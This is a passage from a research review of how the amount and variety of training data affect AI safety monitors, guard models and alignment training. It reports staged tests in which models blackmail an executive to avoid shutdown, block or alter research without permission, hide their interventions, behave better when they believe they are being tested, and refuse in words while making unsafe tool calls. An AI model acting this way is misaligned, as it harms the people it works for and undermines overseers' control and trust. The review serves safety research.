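A developer who wants a lower error can label more examples or move to a larger model. Wu and Wei tested whether their laws could predict which option would use fewer resources, measured as parameters times labels. In one case, they had results for models up to 7B with up to 10,000 labels each, and wanted an error of 0.13. The laws predicted that the 7B model would need 14,900 labels and a 14B model 7,230. In billions of parameters times labels, that is about 113,000 for the 7B model and 107,000 for the 14B model, so the 14B model would use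 slightly fewer resources, and measurements confirmed this.

They repeated the test on 45 cases in which one option cost at most half as much as the other. They also refitted the formulas from Hoffmann's and Kaplan's teams to the same probe results and used them to choose between the same options.

| Method | Correct choices out of 45 |
|---|---|
| The two probe laws | 33 (73%) |
| Add labels until the curve flattens, then change model | 26 (58%) |
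| Kaplan's formula, with a floor added | 20 (44%) |
| Hoffmann's formula | 17 (38%) |

Both pretraining formulas did worse than a coin toss would on average. Wu and Wei had refitted the constants, so the problem lay in the form of the equations. Hoffmann's formula adds separate terms for model size and data, so an extra label lowers the error by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Kaplan's formula links the two but did only slightly better, so another difference probably matters. In both formulas, the error grows without limit as the data shrinks towards zero, whereas a probe starts at 0.5 and may barely improve over the first few hundred labels.

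Safety monitors therefore follow a power law in model size, as pretraining does, but a different curve for data. Some of this difference may arise because pretraining studies rarely include models that have seen almost no text. If they did, their curves might also start flat. Wu and Wei also chose their label formula after comparing six candidates on the truth data, and the 45 cases share models and tasks, so the 73% figure may be slightly too high. In a separate test, they predicted the error of the next larger model at the largest number of labels to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. Across the whole label curve, only 47% of predictions were that close.

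### What minimal pairs leave untested

Wu and Wei trained and tested on minimal pairs built in the same way, so their curves don't show how many labels a monitor needs for real traffic. Minimal pairs stop a probe from succeeding just by spotting alarming words. In real traffic, harmful and harmless messages usually also differ in topic, tone and length, which could make them easier to tell apart. But real users also raise subjects and use styles that the training data lacks, which could make it harder.

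The jailbreak results are similarly limited because the training and test examples use the same collection of 261 disguises. The test therefore measures how well the monitor handles new requests in familiar disguises, but not how well it handles new disguises or attackers who adapt to it. The truth test is stricter because it uses kinds of fact, such as given names, that are absent from the training set.

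There is some evidence that training on minimal pairs also improves performance on other examples. *SafetyPairs* (2025) added minimal pairs of images to the training data of simple probes, which improved their performance on unseen ordinary images, especially when training data was scarce.

Deployed monitors also read fine-tuned models, whereas Wu and Wei fitted their laws to base models. In all 56 measurements on the chat versions of Qwen2.5, the last-token probe had a lower error than the base-model law predicted, by 0.084 on average. A monitor for a chat model may therefore need fewer labels than the laws predict.

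### Fine-tuned guard models

A guard model is a separate language model that developers fine-tune to flag harmful text. Unlike a probe, it can learn new representations of the text, not only new weights for existing ones. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained guard models on examples that a language model had written from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. At a fixed rate of false alarms, the guard models caught substantially more jailbreak attempts as the training data grew. Adding harmless examples on the permitted topics improved detection by over 40%, even though the training data already included ordinary harmless text.

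In other studies, performance levelled off early. In *PSRT* (2025), which adapted reasoning guard models to work faster, 2,500 or 5,000 examples were generally enough, and going up to 40,000 brought no significant gain. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) trained a classifier on how a probe's score changes while a model reasons. Its accuracy rose steeply up to a few thousand examples and then hardly changed. Both studies used public test sets, which may have been too easy to show further progress. The second classifier also relied on an already trained probe, so the few thousand examples were only part of the data it needed.

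Cunningham and colleagues give stronger evidence of a plateau. They trained their all-layer probe on about a quarter of their data and found that more examples didn't improve it. Their test set contained about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break through the safeguards, none of whom had contributed training data. This fits the idea that a probe soon extracts most of the useful information in the activations, while a guard model can keep learning from more examples.

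Cunningham and colleagues improved on the probe by combining it with a guard model, because the two tended to make different mistakes. In their final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the guard model. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

### Updating a guard model after one example

Developers may also need to update a monitor quickly when someone finds a new way around it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) gave an 8-billion-parameter guard model one successful example of each of six attack strategies. After fine-tuning, the success rate fell more than 240-fold on average for attacks using the same strategies, and more than 15-fold for variants the model hadn't seen. The model refused only slightly more ordinary queries than before.

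Peng and colleagues expanded the single example per strategy into a larger training set. A language model used each example to write about 1,000 similar attacks with different harmful goals, and the team added ordinary queries. After training on this set, attacks succeeded about 1.3% of the time on average across familiar and unseen variants, compared with 12% when the team replaced the generated attacks with repeated copies of the original examples. Both training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from having different examples, not from training on more of them.

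## Does the variety of safety data matter more than the amount?

The variety of safety data can matter more than the amount, especially when the data leaves out a whole kind of situation, such as a model using tools. Within one kind of situation, such as harmful chat requests, extra variety has often made little difference. In Anthropic's experiments, the most detailed so far, the quality of the example answers mattered at least as much as the variety or amount of data.

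### Chat training and tool use

Developers increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out tasks through tools, such as those for sending email or running code. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes staged tests of models in this role. In one test, the model manages a company's email and has a goal to pursue. The messages it reads show that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short account of how the company dealt with the problem.

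Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations in the longer technical version of *Teaching Claude Why*. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Training for other abilities might have taught bad habits that spread. Or safety training might not have covered some situations, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety data was ordinary chat without tool use, which had been enough while people mostly chatted with the models. The data had poor coverage, meaning that it included too few of the kinds of situations the model would meet. In an unfamiliar setting, they argue, the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaves as AIs do in science fiction. To test this, they changed the AI's name in a scenario about sabotaging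 cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI wasn't called Claude, which suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour partly to the name.

They also ran a scaled-down version of safety training on a smaller model, and the rate of misbehaviour fell slightly before levelling off early. If safety training had been rewarding blackmail, the rate should have risen. But this run focused on safety data, so it is weaker evidence against the idea that training for other abilities caused the misbehaviour. The success of better safety data, described below, doesn't identify the cause either, since good data could correct the misbehaviour whatever its source.

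### Thirty million tokens for seven points

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training on scenarios like the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of these scenarios, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then sampled answers and kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the AI behaved well. Training on these transcripts lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to only 15% on three staged tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

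They then generated new answers by giving the model extra instructions, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, and removed these instructions before training. The AI in the resulting transcripts still behaved well, but it more often explained its decision in terms of its values. Training on these answers cut the rate to about 3%. When the team repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset, the results were similar, so the improvement didn't come from having more data.

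The most efficient dataset was quite different from the tests. It consists of conversations in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs, declines to pick a number and recommends that the people responsible decide together. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests.

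| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

More data still helped when the recipe stayed the same. Nearly tripling the test-like data with ethical reasoning cut the rate from about 3% to about 1%. That implies an exponent of about 1, compared with 0.28 in Hoffmann's pretraining law. But this estimate rests on only two rounded figures, so the exponent could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8.

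The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on scenarios similar to a test can therefore hide a problem without solving it.

### New situations or better answers?

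Another experiment suggests that the advice data succeeded because of its answers rather than its unusual situations. To make the data, Claude drafted a user's message and then improved it. It answered the message after being encouraged to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document setting out how Claude should behave. Finally, it rewrote the answer to match the constitution more closely. Skipping the step that improved the user's message raised the rate of misbehaviour to 2%, which was within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, barely better than the 22% without any of this training.

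The dilemmas were of the same kind with and without the rewriting, so new situations alone did very little. The advice data still consisted of chats without tool use, but it made the model behave better as an agent. Perhaps Claude 4's safety data lacked examples of reasoning about rules, oversight and self-interest, which a model can learn in one setting and use in another.

Adding variety directly had a smaller effect. Kutasov and colleagues took the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4 and trained it with reinforcement learning on harmful requests and attempts to get around its safeguards. They made versions of some of these prompts with tool descriptions and more varied system prompts, the developer's instructions that come before the user's message. The user's message stayed the same, and the model never needed the tools. Mixing in these versions made the model improve faster on the staged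 tests, by an amount they call "small but significant". They changed the tools and system prompts together, so we can't tell which helped.

### Hundreds of millions of tokens of documents

Document training, which uses ordinary prose about how an AI should behave, took more than the few million tokens that were enough for the advice data. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then on a small set of generic chat transcripts. With a large, carefully built collection, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

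They also found that the blackmail rate fell as the document collection grew, and was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest size they tried. The smaller collections weren't random samples of the larger ones, so differences in content may explain part of the trend. *Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 study of document training, suggests that much less data than it used might have had a similar effect.

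To make the documents varied, Claude listed about 100 types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split them into several thousand subtypes before writing any. Adding about 12,000 stories, or 30 million tokens, to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The team isn't sure which features of the stories mattered. They didn't compare varied and uniform collections of the same size, so their results don't separate the effect of variety from the effect of amount.

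The improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. The models that started with documents and better chat data kept their lead throughout.

### New tests, new failures

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, although Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like it. Other staged tests still reveal problems. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of an AI research project that the models had supposedly objected to. Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or changed the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Opus 4.6 did so in 13. Both told the team what they had done. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened in 19 runs and hid it in 11.

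Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these rates don't measure how often models would behave this way in real use. When Anthropic published the original tests, it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. Staged tests can also underestimate misbehaviour. In the original tests, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test.

### Refusing in chat and acting anyway

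Models from other companies also show a gap between chat and tool use. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, posing each request once as plain chat and once with tools available. A tool call counted as unsafe if it broke one of 20 fixed rules, for example by entering "skip_approval" where the tool required an approval number.

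| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Refused requests that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

The wording of the requests may account for some of the gap, because the versions with tools told the model to use them. Command R's low figure is also misleading, because it used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe. Safety reminders in the system prompt helped some models much more than others, cutting the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

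Gupta and colleagues also found a pattern in each model's activations that was associated with refusal. In four of the five models, this pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern made an unsafe call more likely. Restoring the pattern to its chat level prevented some of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. So the unsafe calls happen partly because tools weaken the refusal the models learned in chat.

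A model can even refuse in words and act unsafely within a single response. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a leading model that said it must follow data protection rules while calling tools to query clinical data and export a document with forbidden settings.

Refusal training on chat data without tools sometimes carries over to tool use, but developers can't rely on it. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports three combinations of model and training recipe in which refusals carried over while the models still made 95% to 99% of harmless tool calls. With the same recipe, two other models stopped using tools even for harmless requests, and another produced repetitive nonsense.

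### Dataset size across 1,449 methods

A much larger collection of experiments also suggests that adding data isn't the main way to improve safety training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise ways to fix ten problems in small open models, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy. Each agent proposed a training method and a dataset, trained a model for about half an hour on one GPU and received a score based on several safety tests. The agents produced 1,601 methods, and Chen and colleagues could extract the training set size from 1,449 of the descriptions.

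For seven of the ten problems, dataset size had almost no relationship to score. The rank correlations were between −0.12 and 0.11, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that a larger dataset always went with a higher score. Power seeking was the clearest exception, with a correlation of 0.64. On that problem, the lowest-scoring tenth of methods used 286 examples on average and the highest-scoring tenth used 530. Hallucination had a similar correlation, but the averages for its lowest- and highest-scoring tenths were nearly the same, at 2,730 and 2,845 examples. Reward hacking had a correlation of 0.44, based on only 34 methods.

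As Chen and colleagues point out, this is a correlation, not a data-scaling experiment. The agents chose the dataset sizes themselves, and the methods differed in their training objectives, filtering and settings. If an agent tended to add data when a method was doing badly, larger datasets would be associated with lower scores even if the extra data helped. The range of sizes was also narrow for each problem. If nearly every method for hallucination used about 2,800 examples, we can't infer from the results what would happen with 280 or 28,000. With half an hour of training, a method could make only limited use of a very large dataset.

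In a more controlled test on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues limited which parts of a method the agents could change. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the best score was 6.0% using public data and 4.5% when the agents could also create their own. Allowing one more training objective, which keeps the model's answers close to those of a frozen copy, raised the best score to 18.7%. With no restrictions, it was 26.4%. Each condition was a single run on one small model, but in these runs better data didn't make up for a poor training objective.

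Small datasets can also be effective for large models. In another experiment, an agent could change only the data used to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on an audit covering all ten problems, compared with 72% for the released version. However, the early version had already received some safety training, and the agent had tested more than 50 solutions on that audit.

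### Varying one thing at a time

To separate variety from amount, researchers need to keep one fixed while they change the other. *SIGMA*, a study from Apple (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), does half of this and also tests Anthropic's result on another company's model. An open Qwen model with 27 billion parameters wrote its own ethical dilemmas, based on principles adapted from Claude's constitution, and then trained on its best answers. All the data was chat. The model wrote up to eight pairs of prompts from each of 935 scenarios, and the prompts in each pair differed in one important fact, such as whether someone had authorised an action.

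The table shows results from Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which kept all 935 scenarios but varied how many times each was used. The prompt counts are approximate except for the full set. The other columns give the average rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's staged tests, a harm score on AgentHarm (which gives agents harmful tasks), and the rate of power-seeking behaviour on a third test.

| Uses of each scenario | Prompts | Staged tests | AgentHarm | Power seeking |
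|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 79.1% | 22.6 | 56.6% |
| 1 | 1,800 | 9.8% | 16.0 | 18.4% |
| 2 | 3,600 | 1.1% | 16.3 | 17.1% |
| 4 | 7,100 | 3.3% | 15.9 | 17.1% |
| 8 | 14,274 | 3.8% | 14.8 | 19.7% |

Most of the improvement came with the smallest dataset, and using each scenario more than twice added little. The misbehavior rate seems to fall quickly to a floor, although chance differences between training runs could hide a slow trend. The kind of data mattered more than the amount. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on 1,900 examples built around STAR-1, the source of Yong and Bach's 50 refusal examples. The model still misbehaved in 27.2% of the staged tests, nearly three times the rate after training on about as many of the study's own dilemmas.

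The result supports Anthropic's claim that chat about ethical dilemmas can improve behaviour with tools, but the benefit was uneven. The harm score on AgentHarm fell by only about a third. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the model from reasoning before it answered, its rate of misbehaviour on the staged tests rose from 3.8% to 38.4%. They also didn't vary the number of scenarios, so the experiment shows that extra examples of the same scenarios add little, but it doesn't show whether extra scenarios would add more.

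Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They used DPO to train Llama and Qwen chat models on different numbers of examples, drawn from one to six harmful topics and one to twelve styles of attack, then tested them on topics and attacks that weren't in the training data. Adding examples had a stronger effect than adding variety, which helped in some cases but not significantly. Most of the benefit came from the first 2,000 examples, except in the smaller Qwen model, which kept improving steadily.

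This experiment is the most direct comparison of variety and amount, but the variety was limited. Every example was a harmful chat request, often disguised, and the models had already learned to refuse many of them. The experiment is therefore little evidence about the effect of adding a new kind of situation, such as tool use. Adding much more data also had a drawback, since with 50,000 examples the smaller Llama model refused up to 70% of a set of difficult but harmless requests.

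Other studies change variety and amount together. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), a model trained on several types of attack resisted new attacks better than one trained on 63,000 examples from a single collection, but the first model also had more data. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) kept the number of human judgements fixed and spread them over fewer prompts. Results held up with a quarter of the prompts, but with one sixty-fourth the trained model was barely better than the original. The number of training pairs also fell, so either change could explain the weaker result.

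Training on narrow data can even make a model behave worse. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour increased misbehaviour on tests from a matching domain in all four models studied.

Capability data can also reach a point where more variety stops helping. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) fixed the training set at 50 worked solutions and found little difference whether the solutions covered 10, 25 or 50 distinct problems. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) trained search agents for the same number of steps on 9,000, 15,000 or 45,000 distinct examples. The best versions from these runs performed about equally well, although training was more stable with the largest set.

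*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It measured how well training covered the states a model encounters while writing answers. A single problem covered 71.5% of the states in a held-out sample, and 16 different problems covered 98.9%. A model trained on those 16 did as well as one trained on the full dataset. An extra problem helped only if it led the model into new states.

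The same principle could explain why training on another disguise for a harmful request helps little while training on a new kind of ethical reasoning helps a lot. But none of these safety studies measured coverage this way, and a developer can't easily list in advance every situation an agent will meet.

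## Can documents about principles stand in for examples of every case?

Documents about how an AI should behave can replace some examples but not all. They can determine which lesson a model learns from ambiguous examples. They are much less effective at teaching rules that no example demonstrates. In the largest test so far, a small number of contrary examples cancelled most of the documents' effect.

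Documents about principles might make up for two weaknesses of demonstrations. A set of demonstrations can leave out a whole kind of situation, as Claude 4's safety data left out tool use. It can also be ambiguous, because the right action in every example may fit more than one motive. A model that learns to refuse to help with fraud may have learned to protect people, or only to react to the word "fraud". If documents could teach the model what its developers want and why, it might need only a few demonstrations to work out how to act in other situations.

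### How document training works

Document training usually comes after pretraining and before fine-tuning on chats and demonstrations. Developers start with a short specification of the rules, values or facts they want the model to learn. They use a language model to expand it into thousands or millions of documents, such as memos, news articles, lecture transcripts and stories. They then train the new model on these documents as in pretraining, often mixing in ordinary pretraining text so that the model doesn't forget what it knew.

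Training on these documents relies on the model's ability to learn a statement in one setting and act on it in another, because the documents don't show the model's own conversations with users. If the model has been trained on many statements that AI assistants report their mistakes, and fine-tuning then teaches it to be an AI assistant, it may start reporting its mistakes without having seen a demonstration.

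### Identical fine-tuning, different values

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that documents about principles can shape a model's behavior in cases its examples don't cover. The researchers trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different documents, then fine-tuned both on the same chats, in which an assistant stated cheese preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a belief in affordable goods, and the other's by a fondness for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

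The effect is less dependable than this example suggests. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could on six models, using the same two values, for a total of twelve comparisons. The documents and the cheese chats together clearly did more than the sum of their separate effects in six comparisons and marginally more in one. The result was uncertain in the other five.

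Li and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to a real safety problem. They wrote a specification explaining how an AI should think about being shut down or replaced, and why, and trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on documents about the specification. They then fine-tuned the models on single-turn conversations and ran them through Anthropic's staged tests of email agents. The average rate of misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Fine-tuning on answers with written-out reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%.

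The team kept the documents fixed at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning set from 1,250 to 80,000 examples to see how many examples the documents could replace. With the documents, the older Qwen model needed about 40 times fewer examples to reach a similar result. The newer one needed about 60 times fewer when the examples contained no reasoning and 10 times fewer when they did. A constant reduction would leave the exponent of a scaling law unchanged, but the reduction varied. With the largest fine-tuning sets, the newer model did about as well without the documents, provided the examples included reasoning. Misbehaviour was close to zero in both versions by then, so a harder test might still have shown a difference.

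The content of the documents also matters. Li and colleagues compared specifications that shared five rules. One listed only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and a third added detailed subrules of the same total length. Models trained on the bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety policy to justify a harmful act. In the older Qwen model, adding reasons cut the rate of such reinterpretation from 20% to 2%, while adding subrules cut it to 12%.

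### Stories about well-behaved AIs

Some documents describe AIs in general rather than a particular set of rules. *Alignment Pretraining* tested the effect of such documents by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The models then answered 4,174 questions, each offering a good action and a tempting bad one. The table shows the share of bad choices before any fine-tuning.

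| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Each question had two options, so a model that guessed would choose badly half the time. The model trained on ordinary web text did only slightly better than that, while training on documents about well-behaved AIs produced a strong preference for good behaviour. For each question in the first column, the training text included about 2,800 documents on a similar scenario, which is close to training on the test itself. The results in the second column are more convincing because no document targeted those questions, although both sets of questions came from writing on AI safety and shared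 a format.

The difference remained after all the models went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which included about 176,000 safety examples and pairs. When instructed in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the good documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

Most of the benefit came from documents added late in training. One version was trained on 500 million tokens of them, all in a final stage that made up about 1% of its training. After fine-tuning, it made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a version trained on about eleven times as many of these tokens, spread throughout training. Developers can therefore add documents to an already pretrained model, which takes far less compute than starting again.

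Multiple-choice answers differ greatly from what an agent does with tools. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained a model similar to its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same documents about well-behaved AIs, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks. A second copy was trained on documents about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither kind. On the original questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than before. On most chat tests, the first two copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On tests with tools, the averages didn't differ significantly.

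If stories about misbehaving AIs help as much as stories about good ones, the documents probably don't work by giving the model a character to imitate. OpenAI suggests that the documents make the subject of AI misconduct more prominent to the model, which may then learn good behaviour faster. The documents' creators replied that they made them in about three days to answer a narrow question, and that the model improved on some of the agent tests the documents targeted most directly. OpenAI's models also had no safety training after the documents, whereas Anthropic's document-trained models did have such training and kept their advantage through reinforcement learning.

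### A charter for trading ships

Baines and colleagues built a setting where they could control what the documents and examples taught. Models acted as dispatchers in a fictional sea-trading region, assigning crews to trading runs. One set of documents described AI dispatchers that always choose the cheapest crew. Another described dispatchers that follow a charter, which never mentions cost. Under the charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, has made fewer than three runs that week and holds any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year, and three further rules break ties.

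The models trained on 1 million to 1 billion tokens of these documents, then on general chat data, and finally on 8,192 sample assignments. In the ambiguous version of the samples, the correct crew under the charter was always also the cheapest, but in the test the two were different.

The documents were very effective at steering the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters. After training on 190 million tokens about the charter and the ambiguous samples, it chose the charter's crew in 90% of test cases. It did so in 5% of cases after documents about profit and in 37% after unrelated text.

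Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 samples (2%) with cases where the two rules conflicted and the sample answer was the cheapest crew. The model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. The model trained on the documents about profit changed less. After 164 samples that favoured the charter, its rate of choosing the cheapest crew fell from 92% to 46%, but it still chose that crew more often than the charter's (38%).

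Only 164 of the fine-tuning samples, or 2%, show which motive to adopt, since the other 8,028 fit both, but those few had a strong effect. After training on unrelated text and 164 samples favouring the charter, GLM followed it in 77% of cases and a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters in 85%. With 190 million tokens of charter documents and only ambiguous samples, the rates were 90% and 75%. In this setting, one clear demonstration had very roughly the same effect as a million tokens of documents.

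The table shows how often models followed the charter as the number of document tokens changed. The third column is for models trained on unrelated text instead of the charter documents.

| Model | Tokens | Unrelated text, ambiguous samples | Charter documents, ambiguous samples | Charter documents, 2% contrary samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 1 million | 21% | 18% | 7% |
| Gemma 12B | 5 million | 29% | 39% | 7% |
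| Gemma 12B | 19 million | 18% | 49% | 9% |
| Gemma 12B | 50 million | 22% | 65% | 9% |
| Gemma 27B | 5 million | 40% | 48% | 5% |
| Gemma 27B | 19 million | 32% | 46% | 6% |
| Gemma 27B | 50 million | 26% | 62% | 8% |
| Gemma 27B | 190 million | 43% | 75% | 5% |
| GLM 110B | 190 million | 37% | 90% | 13% |
| GLM 110B | 1 billion | – | 89% | 17% |

With ambiguous samples, more documents helped until the rate was near its ceiling. The smaller Gemma model gained about 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents. With 2% contrary samples, the number of documents made little difference, and using 50 times as many raised the same model's rate only from 7% to 9%. Each figure comes from a single training run. The third column shows roughly how noisy the results are, since the larger Gemma model's rate ranged from 26% to 43% even though it was trained on no text about the charter.

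A developer who only talked to the GLM model would have missed the change. With or without the contrary samples, it recalled the charter's clauses about equally well, listed them when asked how it would choose a crew, and chose rules over profit about as often in general questions. But when Baines and colleagues raised the price of the charter's crew, the model trained on ambiguous samples kept choosing that crew, while the one with 2% contrary samples increasingly switched to the cheapest.

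The type of fine-tuning also mattered. The team trained a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on the ambiguous task with reinforcement learning instead of supervised fine-tuning. When the model didn't write out its reasoning, the charter documents raised its rate of following the charter by only 8 percentage points compared with unrelated text. When it did, it often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest.

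### Rules that no example demonstrates

Developers want documents to resolve ambiguity in the examples and also to cover situations that the examples leave out. To test the second use, Baines and colleagues used documents that covered all seven clauses of the charter. The samples clearly favoured the charter, but only five of the clauses ever decided the answer in them. The other two were the weekly limit on runs and a tie-break in favour of the crew with more deferrals that quarter.

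The models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents. When one of the two undemonstrated clauses decided the case, the documents raised the share of correct choices from 19% to 53% in the GLM model and from 26% to 37% in the larger Gemma model. So the documents taught the models something about rules they had never practised, but both models still often chose wrongly.

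Some of that improvement came from examples inside the documents. About half of the charter documents included a worked case. In one memo, four crews tie on runs that year and on days since their last job, so the run goes to the crew with four deferrals. When the team replaced the worked cases for the two missing clauses with the same amount of general description, the improvement shrank in both models.

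They went further with the smaller Gemma model and removed the worked cases for every clause. After ambiguous samples, it followed the charter in 37% of cases, compared with 65% with the full documents and 22% with unrelated text. About two thirds of the full documents' benefit had therefore come from the worked cases. The remaining documents still contained some examples. A sample memo from the "qualitative" set compares two named crews, one with three deferrals and the other with one, and explains which should come first. Documents containing only principles might do even worse.

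A second experiment used an invented programming language, "Python 4", in which every line ends with two semicolons and logical operators such as AND must be in capitals. The documents described eight unusual rules, but the sample programs used only four of them. Before training on any samples, the GLM model applied the other four rules in 75% of problems designed to require them. This fell to 68% after 256 samples and 50% after 1,024. The corresponding figures for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model were 48%, 25% and 9%.

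So examples that leave out a rule can weaken what the documents taught about it. The samples may have taught the models that real Python 4 programs don't use those rules. More documents did help, as the GLM model ended at 50% when trained on 200 million tokens about the language, compared with just over 10% when trained on 40 million.

Even fine-tuning on unrelated examples can remove the effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on their test of compassionate reasoning, while a model trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples unrelated to animals. The original gap was also a poor measure of documents against examples, because the documents contained about 27 times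 as many training tokens. Guan and colleagues' refusal training showed a similar loss after 20,000 harmless examples, so the effects of documents seem to be as vulnerable to later fine-tuning as those of other safety data.

### When more documents make a model worse

More documents can also do damage. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) studied training data that teaches something useful along with something harmful in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They wrote documents in which AIs misbehave only in a quarantine mode, marked by an invented token, and behave well everywhere else. They then fine-tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode. If the documents worked, the model would misbehave only in that mode.

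The documents partly worked. Outside quarantine mode, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model with the same system prompts but no documents. On a range of other tests, misbehaviour fell from 41% to 17%. However, a simpler method did better on risky advice and about as well on the other tests. It used no documents, only a system prompt during fine-tuning that openly asked for harmful advice.

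The team then trained nine versions of the model on 10 million to 1.8 billion tokens of documents. Ten million tokens had little effect. The results improved up to 300 million, where the model gave risky advice 26% of the time and misbehaved on 19% of the other tests. At 1.8 billion, the rates were back up to 38% and 26%. The 300 million run was a repeat of the main experiment with a fresh selection of documents, and its rates were 5 and 2 percentage points higher than in the original. The increases of 12 and 7 points between 300 million and 1.8 billion are therefore probably more than chance.

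O'Brien and colleagues suspect the cause is that every document both describes bad behaviour and restricts it to quarantine mode. Language models often learn a statement better than the condition or denial attached to it, so with enough repetition the model may retain the bad behaviour but lose the restriction. They haven't tested this explanation, but the main experiment shows that the restriction was loose. A system prompt that mentioned "quarantine mode" in ordinary words, without the special token, raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to 51%.

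### How the dose curves differ from a pretraining law

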